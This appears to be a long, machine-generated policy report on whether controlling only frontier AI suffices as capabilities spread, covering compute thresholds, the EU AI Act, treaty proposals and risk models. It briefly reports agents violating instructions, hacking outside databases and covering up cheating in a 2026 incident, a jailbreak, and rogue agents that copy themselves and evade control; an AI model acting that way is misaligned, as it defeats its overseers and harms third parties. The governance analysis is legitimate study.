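# Whether controlling only frontier AI is enough when trailing capabilities spread

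## The claim that controlling frontier AI is enough

Many proposals for restricting artificial intelligence apply only to the most capable systems. A government might limit the computing power a company can use to train a single model, or require a licence for any model more capable than those already on sale. In September 2026 Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules for it. Restricting only the most capable systems has practical advantages. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that as long as capability came predictably from huge amounts of computation, regulators could see where the risk arose and aim narrow rules at the few companies best able to bear the cost.

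Controlling only frontier AI may not be enough, because AI capabilities spread. If a government licenses the strongest systems this year and anyone can download an equally good model next year, licensing may only delay the danger by a year.

In June 2026, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable, one of the AI company Anthropic's strongest models. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House responded with export controls on Fable and the related model Mythos that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models because the rule was too complex to comply with. On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model was only slightly less capable than Fable, according to the Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese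 rivals*, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it later that month.

Whether such an event matters depends on which harms one is worried about. The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given date, released or not. A *trailing actor* is anyone who gets a capability after the frontier developers do, by training a model, copying one or downloading one. Downloading is the easy route, but it requires an *open-weight model*, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and users can get past its built-in safeguards by training it a little further, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

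The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to trailing actors. For open-weight models, this lag is now a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts several flagship releases roughly two to six months behind the best proprietary models on the market. A *danger threshold* is a fixed level of capability at which a system could cause or enable a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a similar "capability threshold", at which a model may pose unacceptable risks to society unless they are mitigated. That condition matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the mitigations.

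### Misuse and loss of control

*Tool AI* answers questions or carries out tasks on request and leaves the decisions to a person. An *autonomous agent* pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser. The same model can often serve as either, depending on the software around it.

AI could cause a catastrophe in two ways. In *misuse*, a person who wants to do harm uses a model to gain skills they lack, such as breaking into a power company's network or growing a pathogen. In *loss of control*, an AI agent acts against everyone's wishes, including those of its developers and operators.

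Misused AI can be dangerous without being an agent. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* largely dismisses talk of machines acting on their own motives, but still grants that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage. Loss of control doesn't require a machine with a will of its own either. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents violated their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating, even though Breakthrough Journal may well be right that there is little evidence of volition in what they did.

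Catastrophic misuse and loss of control also have different risk factors. The risk of misuse depends at least as much on how many people have the model as on how capable it is, because each additional download might reach someone who wants to use it for an attack. Loss of control depends much less on users' intentions than on what the agent can do, how much computing power it can get, and whether its developers have managed to make it behave as intended.

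One model can raise concerns about both misuse and loss of control. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, saying it could find and exploit serious software flaws, and the headlines were about hacking. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argued that policymakers should instead treat the model as a loss-of-control problem. The two risks can also overlap, since a person could deliberately release an agent with a destructive goal and then be unable to stop it.

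### The argument in four premises

The case for controlling only the frontier needs something like the following premises:

1. A catastrophe requires an AI system above some level of capability.
2. Only frontier systems are above that level, or else a system is dangerous only while it is ahead of the others.
3. Trailing actors reach the same capability after a lag.
4. The lag is long enough for society to prepare.

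If all four hold, a government can control the frontier, let everyone else catch up later, and expect no catastrophe from the followers.

Premise 2 can be read in two ways, and the rest of the argument depends on which one its defender picks. The first is that only frontier systems happen to be above the danger threshold at the moment. This could be true this year and false next year even if nobody builds anything stronger, so the argument would depend entirely on the lag. The second is that danger comes from being ahead, because a system can do catastrophic harm only when no comparable system opposes it. On this reading, last year's frontier model becomes safer as better ones appear, and it hardly matters who downloads it.

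The habit of treating "most capable" and "dangerous" as the same thing comes from a reasonable proxy in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The white paper defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Because nobody could predict which models those would be, it suggested that regulators look at models that advance the state of the art, and initially identify them by looking for training runs that use a very large amount of computation. Anderljung and colleagues judged that no model in use at the time had reached that level of danger, so the next, stronger generation was the sensible place to look. They also recognized that the proxy would become inadequate, because once someone has identified a dangerous system, it becomes possible to pick out training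 runs likely to reproduce its capabilities even though they fall short of the state of the art.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, that a catastrophe takes some minimum of capability. But models that frontier rules don't cover may have that capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training took about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for the language model GPT-3 in the same year, and biological design tools like it could help in making weapons. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately exclude such specialised models from their definition of frontier AI and would regulate them separately.

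Premise 2 divides people more sharply. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) is its plainest recent defence. danielms, who discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until one is too powerful to contain. danielms argues that current open-weight models are not intelligent enough to start that process and cannot work for long enough, and that developers behind the frontier lack the computing power for it in any case. On this view, stopping frontier development would be enough, with no need to ban open weights. The argument is reasonable for that one catastrophe, but it doesn't address whether a downloaded model could help somebody attack a power grid. Its claim about intelligence also covers only current open-weight models, so it may not hold for next year's.

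On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Under the proposal in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, the requirement would depend on what a model can do, so a model would not be exempt just because a stronger one exists. The blogger thezvi goes further in *AI #179 Part 2*, saying that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. This seems hard to deny for cyberattacks and weapons, unless one thinks other defences will be good enough.

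Both sides agree that trailing actors follow the leaders after a lag. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect capabilities to spread even if the leaders share nothing, because the price of training a model to a given performance keeps falling. They conclude that oversight of the leading developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". People disagree about whether a cap on the leaders would also slow the followers.

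The sharpest disagreement is over premise 4, that the lag is long enough. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, tests by the British government's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months previously. The institute warned that defenders now have less time. Amodei is worried about biology. He writes that a capable model might quickly help turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence takes years at best. A six-month lag would be too short to build that defence.

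Yet the Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats a six-month lag as tolerable. It describes the takeover threat from open-weight models as limited because, if the leading companies make their own systems safe, those systems will have six months to give warning and help prepare. That is a large assumption, and the post says that nobody currently knows how to make such systems safe.

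Astral Codex Ten treats human misuse as a greater concern. It argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly to small ones. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so a first attack with a few victims would bring a ban. The post concedes that nobody might attempt an attack between those two points, because attacks are so rare and AI is progressing so fast. The argument has a further problem, which is that a ban at that stage would do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

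### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between two aims a policy can have, which makes much of this disagreement easier to follow.

A *frontier target* concerns whichever systems are most capable at the time. Toner's example is a government that wants to know how fast the world is advancing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Such a government can watch only the largest and most expensive systems.

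A policy with a *fixed-capability target* aims to control one level of capability, and has to keep working however old or cheap that capability becomes. Her example is the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level falls quickly once somebody has reached it, so the number of people a government would have to watch grows every year.

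A measure that suits one aim can be useless for the other. Toner notes that export controls on chips will never stop someone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement. They are much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the computing clusters behind frontier models, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed as of July 2026, is also aimed at the frontier. Its core request, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, is for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

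Amodei has one aim of each type. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States has and gain permanent military superiority. This fear is about who is ahead, so he says it does not matter whether those models have open weights. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China to prevent this. He also fears misuse and badly behaved models, and he wants the tests to address those risks.

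Some people reply to Toner that the frontier is what matters even for a fixed capability, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. She accepts this up to a point, but sees it as one part of a broader effort to use the lag before a capability spreads to build defences. How well newer models can defend against older ones surely depends on the field. For example, Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

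Toner also says that her argument does not cover loss of control. Bad people have long had access to new tools, and societies have usually coped by adapting. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work with machines more capable than humans, which societies have never faced.

This exemption limits what her essay shows. She explains why controlling only the frontier will not keep a hacking or weapons capability out of the wrong hands for long, but not whether it would work against a rogue agent. That depends on whether loss of control is itself a frontier target. If an agent can take over only by overpowering every other system, including those people use to restrain it, then the leading systems are the dangerous ones and a government can concentrate on them. But if any agent above a fixed level can copy itself, pay for its own computing power and stay out of reach, the cost of building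 a dangerous agent falls each year, as the cost of hacking skill does. Her doubt about adaptation would then add to the problem, because premise 4 depends on people adapting in time.

So a plan can be enough to prevent one catastrophe but not the other. If companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. Such a halt would remove the danger of recursive self-improvement in the leading laboratories, and users would lose very little. Whether it would prevent misuse depends on when it comes. If the frontier stops short of the level at which a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the followers stop there too, nobody gets that help. If the frontier has already passed the level needed to break into hospitals and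 power companies, the followers can still catch up to where the leaders stopped.

Secrecy has the opposite weakness. A company that guards its strongest model and screens every customer gives terrorists little help, but it may still be running thousands of agents on its own machines, and secrecy does not ensure that they follow instructions. 80,000 Hours similarly criticizes safety checkpoints that apply only once a model comes close to a dangerous level, because by then the model already exists, hackers could steal it, and a capable enough one might try to escape.

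## Where restriction plans draw their lines

A government that wants to restrict dangerous AI needs a rule for deciding which models to restrict. Most plans use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) a developer uses to train a model. A *compute cap* is a legal or agreed limit on that number.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. They would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they use compute as a proxy for danger, as Anderljung and colleagues did in their white paper. They chose compute because operations are relatively easy to define and measure, and a developer can estimate them before a run starts.

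### Fixed, moving and capability-based lines

The simplest line is a fixed amount of compute, say 10^25 operations. In year one, it covers every model that takes more than that to train. But as methods improve, the same capability takes less compute. Scher and colleagues, in the version of their proposal in the proceedings of the 2026 IASEAI conference on AI safety, use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, the capability takes 81 times less compute in year five than in year one. A developer can then match a model that took 10^25 operations in year one with about 1.2 × 10^23, far below the line. A developer who trains right at the line in year five gets a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^26 operations in year one.

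A moving line follows the largest current models instead. Suppose regulators watch every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Sevilla and Roldán's 2024 estimate, which Scher and colleagues cite, was that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the line rises 256-fold by year five, while the compute needed to match year one's best model falls 81-fold. A new model of that quality would be ten times above the line in year one and about 2,000 times below it in year five. The regulators still watch roughly as many companies as before, but they no longer see anyone who is reproducing year one's best model. A moving line may therefore be fine for a plan that targets the frontier, but it fails completely for one that targets a fixed level of capability.

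The third option is to restrict models based on tests of what they can do, such as whether they can guide a novice through engineering a pathogen. This line may cover only a few frontier models in the first year, but by the fifth it would also cover every cheaper model with the same capability, including one that a small company trained on rented chips. In theory, it's the only one of these lines that doesn't weaken as methods improve. But someone has to test models from a growing number of developers, and can only do so once a model exists. If the developer has already published the weights, a bad result comes too late to prevent the model from spreading.

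Anderljung and Hazell warn in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restrictions on capabilities almost always hinder some good uses. For instance, a language model that refuses to write anything about violence can't help with a novel that contains some. They think such restrictions make most sense where the harm would be especially large, other measures do too little on their own, and access can be restricted without affecting most users.

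### Raising a threshold or lowering it

*Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Models in this class face extra obligations but are not banned.

A developer above the line can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Capability is therefore the deciding factor, and the compute figure mostly determines which models regulators examine without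 being prompted.

The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It isn't obvious whether that means raising or lowering the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the purpose is to keep catching the same capability, while growing training runs are a reason to raise it if the purpose is to catch the leaders. Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, doesn't settle this either, though it calls for regulators to add capability benchmarks to the compute threshold.

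The European Commission explains in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that it may update the 10^25 FLOP threshold so that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". This points towards raising the threshold as models advance, but it hasn't changed yet. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

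If the Act's compute threshold were raised, some trailing models now above it would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though they would be just as capable as before. The Commission could still designate them individually.

Anthony Aguirre wants to move his threshold in the other direction. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, last revised in March 2025) proposes to stop the development of AGI and superintelligence and build more limited systems instead. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are highly capable, highly autonomous and very general all at once. Developers could still build self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and capable general systems that take no independent action. In effect, the plan tries to keep AI a tool.

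In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 operations and running a system at 10^20 operations per second. The training cap was higher than the compute used to train any model at the time of writing. Below that cap, the *Appendixes* base the rules on a system's capability, autonomy and generality. Systems weak in all three would face no requirements, while those strong in two would need registration and independent safety audits. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training starts, and the developer would have to build in a kill switch that nobody can remove. It is hard to see how an open-weight model could meet that last requirement.

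Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year, and he concedes that if the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". He would therefore let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the agency would have to cut the cap from 10^27 to about 1.2 × 10^25 by year five to keep forbidding the same capability. That is just above the 10^25 at which developers would only have to register their training runs in year one. Part of the plan's appeal is that it burdens only a few major companies, which would be much less true under the lower cap.

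Other parts of the plan also deal with followers. Developers can catch up cheaply through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The accounting rules in Keep the Future Human would require them to add the stronger model's compute to their own, so a small copy of a forbidden model would also be forbidden. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models from safety criteria. He would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguards they can, and that even closed models will spread unless their developers guard them very well.

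The plan is more lenient on liability. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would normally face strict liability, meaning they pay for any harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. A developer could avoid this just by providing credible estimates that its model's compute stayed below a threshold, set at least ten times lower than the caps. At a threefold gain each year, a tenfold gap closes in a little over two years. Unless regulators lowered the threshold in time, a developer could then match the strongest model that was legal at the start and face only ordinary liability. The licensing rules would still apply, so such a system would be only partly exempt from the plan's restrictions.

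### Plans that reject tolerance of trailing systems

The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Some developers had already exceeded the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek, whose Chinese open-weight model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

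Other proposals set different compute thresholds, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25 until adequate safety measures exist. Miotti and Wasil would have an international consortium take over at 10^24. Cass-Beggs and colleagues refer to levels of risk instead of compute. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the one in the halt proposal, which suggests that these numbers are mostly guesses, as Scher and colleagues say of their own.

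They also say explicitly that a compute cap would not be enough. Their draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips take around a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a run at the banned level of 10^24 would take about two years. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the same capability would need only about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in year five, barely above the point where monitoring begins, and the same 16 chips could complete the run in less than nine days.

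The plan from Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as training. If algorithms kept improving, they argue, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters until even ordinary consumer computers became dangerous, and monitoring those may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. They also worry that algorithms could improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in computing power on its own. The coalition would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, and inspectors would check that larger training runs use only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

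The draft treaty's proponents reject the idea that other countries can safely catch up later. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might draw level in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want global enforcement. They also insist on finding the chips that people already own, because the danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips, even if their share of all chips shrinks. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities.

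Restriction plans allow existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations as of mid-2025. Many had open weights, and no treaty could feasibly stop people from using those. Their draft treaty instead limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, to prevent large improvements.

This concession is sound only if existing models are safe enough to leave in circulation. The authors judged them safe enough in 2025, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview or Moonshot had released Kimi K3. The paper acknowledges that once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, a government must control how people run AI as well as how they train it. A government adopting the plan today would have to check whether such a system already exists.

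In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw their line mainly by who has a model. They expect the great powers to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them dominance. They don't think companies can realistically keep their models safe from theft by a rival superpower, and they accept that risk. But they won't accept terrorists and small pariah states having models that could help make weapons of mass destruction, and they think publishing such a model could be a far greater threat than losing it to a superpower.

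Their nonproliferation chapter proposes an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Because the ban is set at a fixed level of capability, it would apply to trailing companies as much as to leading ones. They would also license sales of high-end AI chips, track where each chip goes, and verify the destruction of chips that their owners declare obsolete. There would be little reason to track obsolete chips to their destruction if the aim were to control only frontier AI.

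I expect chip controls to be the weaker half of these restriction plans, because they work only while a rogue actor needs many high-end chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. This supports the view that larger training runs produce better models, but the compute needed for a virologist-level model can still fall. They want companies to guard their research ideas as well as their weights, which might slow the fall, but the chapter includes no limits on the research itself.

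### The case for restricting only the largest models

An advantage of a frontier-only line is that it burdens few firms. When the European Commission described its threshold in 2024, training a model large enough to meet it cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. A university laboratory or a small start-up could ignore the rule.

Controlling frontier AI also directs attention to where new dangers are likely to appear first. Scher and colleagues note that, as of mid-2025, more capable and therefore more hazardous models required larger training runs. A regulator looking for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown should probably start with the largest models.

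Finally, large clusters are hard to hide. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. Hendrycks and colleagues think undeclared ones would be easy to spot in satellite images.

These are good reasons to watch the frontier for new dangers, but much weaker reasons to watch only the frontier once a danger is known. If a capability takes 100,000 chips in year one, it takes about 1,200 in year five at the threefold rate, even if chips get no faster, and a cluster of that size is far easier to overlook. The number of regulated firms also stays small only if regulators keep raising the line, and each increase exempts models they once thought worth watching. A cap on the leaders might also slow the followers, narrowing this gap in oversight, but the line itself does nothing to close it.

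Specialised models like AlphaFold may never come near the line. Anderljung and Hazell describe a drug-discovery model that researchers used to find over 40,000 potential toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Aguirre would make an exception for such cases and put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

A limit on training also does not cover what people do with a model afterwards. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have got better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that large training runs may matter less in future, and warn that their plan could become inadequate if governments wait too long to adopt it.

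## When danger depends on relative strength and when on an absolute level

Premise 2 could mean that last year's AI models stop being dangerous once better ones exist. That is plausible for some harms and clearly wrong for others, and two simple models of harm help tell them apart.

In a *contest*, attackers and defenders both use AI, and the outcome depends on the attacker's capability minus the defender's. In a *one-sided harm*, only the attacker benefits from better AI, so the outcome depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds a fixed level.

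Suppose frontier models start at zero capability and gain ten points a year, and attackers get each model a year late. If the outcome depends on relative strength, defenders who use the newest model stay ten points ahead, so attackers never catch up, however capable their models become. If the defence is a barrier fixed at 45 points, frontier models pass it after four and a half years and the attackers' models pass it a year later. Every model above 45 points then stays dangerous until somebody raises the barrier.

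A cap on the frontier also works differently in the two cases. If a government freezes the frontier at 40 points, the barrier at 45 holds as long as the followers also stop at 40. In a contest, however, attackers who reach 40 a year later have caught up with the defenders, who lose the lead that kept them safe. The belief that old models are safe because defenders have newer ones is therefore a good reason to watch the frontier but a rather poor reason to cap it, unless the attacker is itself a frontier system.

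Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training that closely match these models. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. In their illustration, a developer with a large budget reaches a capability first and is well beyond it by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it. This lead protects people in a contest if the large developer is on their side, but it doesn't protect anyone from a one-sided harm, where the access effect determines how many people can do damage.

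### The case for relative strength

The most careful argument that rogue AI would lose a contest is *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an equivalent one and gain about as much. If people with obedient AI hold 99% of the world's resources and a rogue system holds 1%, the rogue system should end up with roughly 1% of the influence.

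"Stealing" here means copying. The name comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

For a rogue agent running on an old model, the argument looks even better, because its opponents have stronger models as well as more resources. But the opponents must also be able to use these advantages. Wei Dai, in the comments on paulfchristiano's post, doubts that people could copy a complex or subtle strategy they don't understand. An AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, a handicap that a rogue doesn't have.

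paulfchristiano replies that the user doesn't need to understand the strategy. The user would want something like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", and an AI trained to imitate an even smarter one would know everything the rogue knows about which resources are worth having. This answers the objection only if the training works as intended, so the argument assumes much of what alignment researchers are still trying to achieve.

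He also concedes that unaligned systems might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the distant future than people do, and worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai thinks even a one-time advantage could make humanity lose much of the future's potential value.

The assumption has a more basic limit when applied to misuse, because it concerns influence, which both sides can accumulate, and has little bearing on destruction. For example, a government can't protect itself from a terrorist's virus by copying the terrorist's plan and making another virus.

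Another argument for relative strength is that law-abiding companies and governments own most of the world's AI chips, so defenders can run far more copies of a model even if criminals have it too. Whether this is enough depends on how much more defence costs than attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) measures this by dividing what the defender invests by the least an attacker must invest to reach a given level of success. If an attacker can beat a $1 billion defence with $1 million, the ratio is 1,000, and a defender who spends 100 times as much as the attacker still loses.

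Most of those chips are also used for other things. A data centre that runs marketing software doesn't make a water company more secure unless somebody pays to use it for that. And defenders have to protect many places at once. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. If defenders have a thousand times an attacker's computing power but divide it evenly among 10,000 hospitals, the attacker has ten times as much as the one hospital it chooses. The defenders' disadvantage in software is smaller than in this example, because one fix can protect every hospital that runs the same program.

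There is also a common argument that other people's AI would find and outcompete a rogue agent behind the frontier, which depends on somebody noticing the agent before it does serious harm and on defenders being able and willing to remove it. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects powerful, well-behaved systems to fail at this in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust their own AI enough to let it act. For example, a defending system might know how to delete a rogue agent from thousands of strangers' computers, but its owners would have good reasons not to let it try, and even a large lead in capability would then be of little use.

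### The case for absolute levels

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*.

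In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from secretly breaking the law, and countries can't reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and some people, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even if doing so would greatly harm them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

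One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government with the best physicists in the world would be little safer there than any other, because its lead in physics would not stop people from making bombs. It could try to ban physics or confiscate glass.

How easy an attack must be to threaten civilization depends on how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons in a year. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons.

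These examples describe a danger threshold in nearly the same sense as this report. An AI model passes the threshold when it enables such a team to complete the task, and the existence of a better model doesn't make the task harder.

Bostrom distinguishes this from another vulnerability, in which a few powerful states have an incentive to use a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first survives. Few others have the means to cause such destruction in that case, so restrictions on frontier AI suit it much better than they suit a world where five-person teams could cause it.

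A fixed barrier need not be permanent. Bostrom treats a vulnerability as a period that opens with a discovery and closes when protection becomes affordable, or never closes if no protection is possible. For AI, the length of that period depends largely on what the protection consists of. Better AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and administer them. Defences that depend on factories and clinics therefore improve far more slowly than the models attackers download, which is why Amodei's claim that biological defences take years matters so much.

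The economist Robin Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. The lack of such data is a good reason to doubt claims that mass destruction has been getting steadily easier, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a new technology supplies the expertise that small groups have lacked. Hanson also worries that policies designed around very unlikely, extreme cases will be bad. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

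### How the number of actors changes the risk

For one-sided harms, the number of people who have a capability can matter more than how dangerous each of them is. Suppose each actor with access to a dangerous model independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of *n* actors does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*. This is about 1% for ten actors and about 63% for a thousand. Over five years, the chance for a thousand actors is more than 99%.

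The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each actor's yearly chance of causing a disaster were one in 100,000, a thousand actors would create a total risk of about 1% a year, the same as ten actors at 0.1%. Nobody has a good estimate of the true figure, which depends on how many people want to cause such a disaster and how many of them would succeed.

Deterrence lowers the risk if it works on the people who might act. If the threat of prison cut each actor's yearly chance by nine tenths, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the total risk from a thousand actors would be about 9.5% a year. But 0.1% may be only an average. Suppose that ten of the thousand each have a 10% chance and the rest have none. The average is the same and the total risk is about 65%, but deterring the other 990 achieves nothing. Bostrom expects the real world to be more like this second case. He finds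 it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. For sufficiently destructive technologies, he considers deterrence inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Actors who use the same model may all succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose the model's instructions for making a weapon have only a 10% chance of working at all, and that if they do work, each actor has a 1% chance per year of using them successfully. The average chance is still 0.1%, and ten actors still give about 1% a year. But a thousand actors give only 10%, and another year adds almost nothing, because if the instructions worked, somebody would almost certainly have used them already. If the instructions do work, though, the outcome is worse than it would be under independence,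 with an expected ten successful attacks a year.

Attacks can also encourage other attacks. Bostrom notes that after one such attack, everyone would know that it was possible. This doesn't change the chance of the first attack, so it hardly matters for a pathogen that needs only one release. But it might take many cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe, and copycats could determine whether there are enough.

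Modest limits on access to a dangerous model might achieve little. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or many thousands. If the answer is equally likely to lie in any of five successive powers of ten, halving the number of people covers only about 6% of that range. A rule that kept a dangerous model from half of its would-be users would reduce the risk by a similarly small amount. But publishing a model that ten organisations had before, so that 10,000 people now have it, covers three of the five powers of ten.

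### When more investment favours defence

The two models treat defences as either keeping pace with AI or not improving at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe study the cases in between, and find that in some conflicts, growing investment by both sides benefits first the attacker and then the defender.

They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an attacker can walk around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much.

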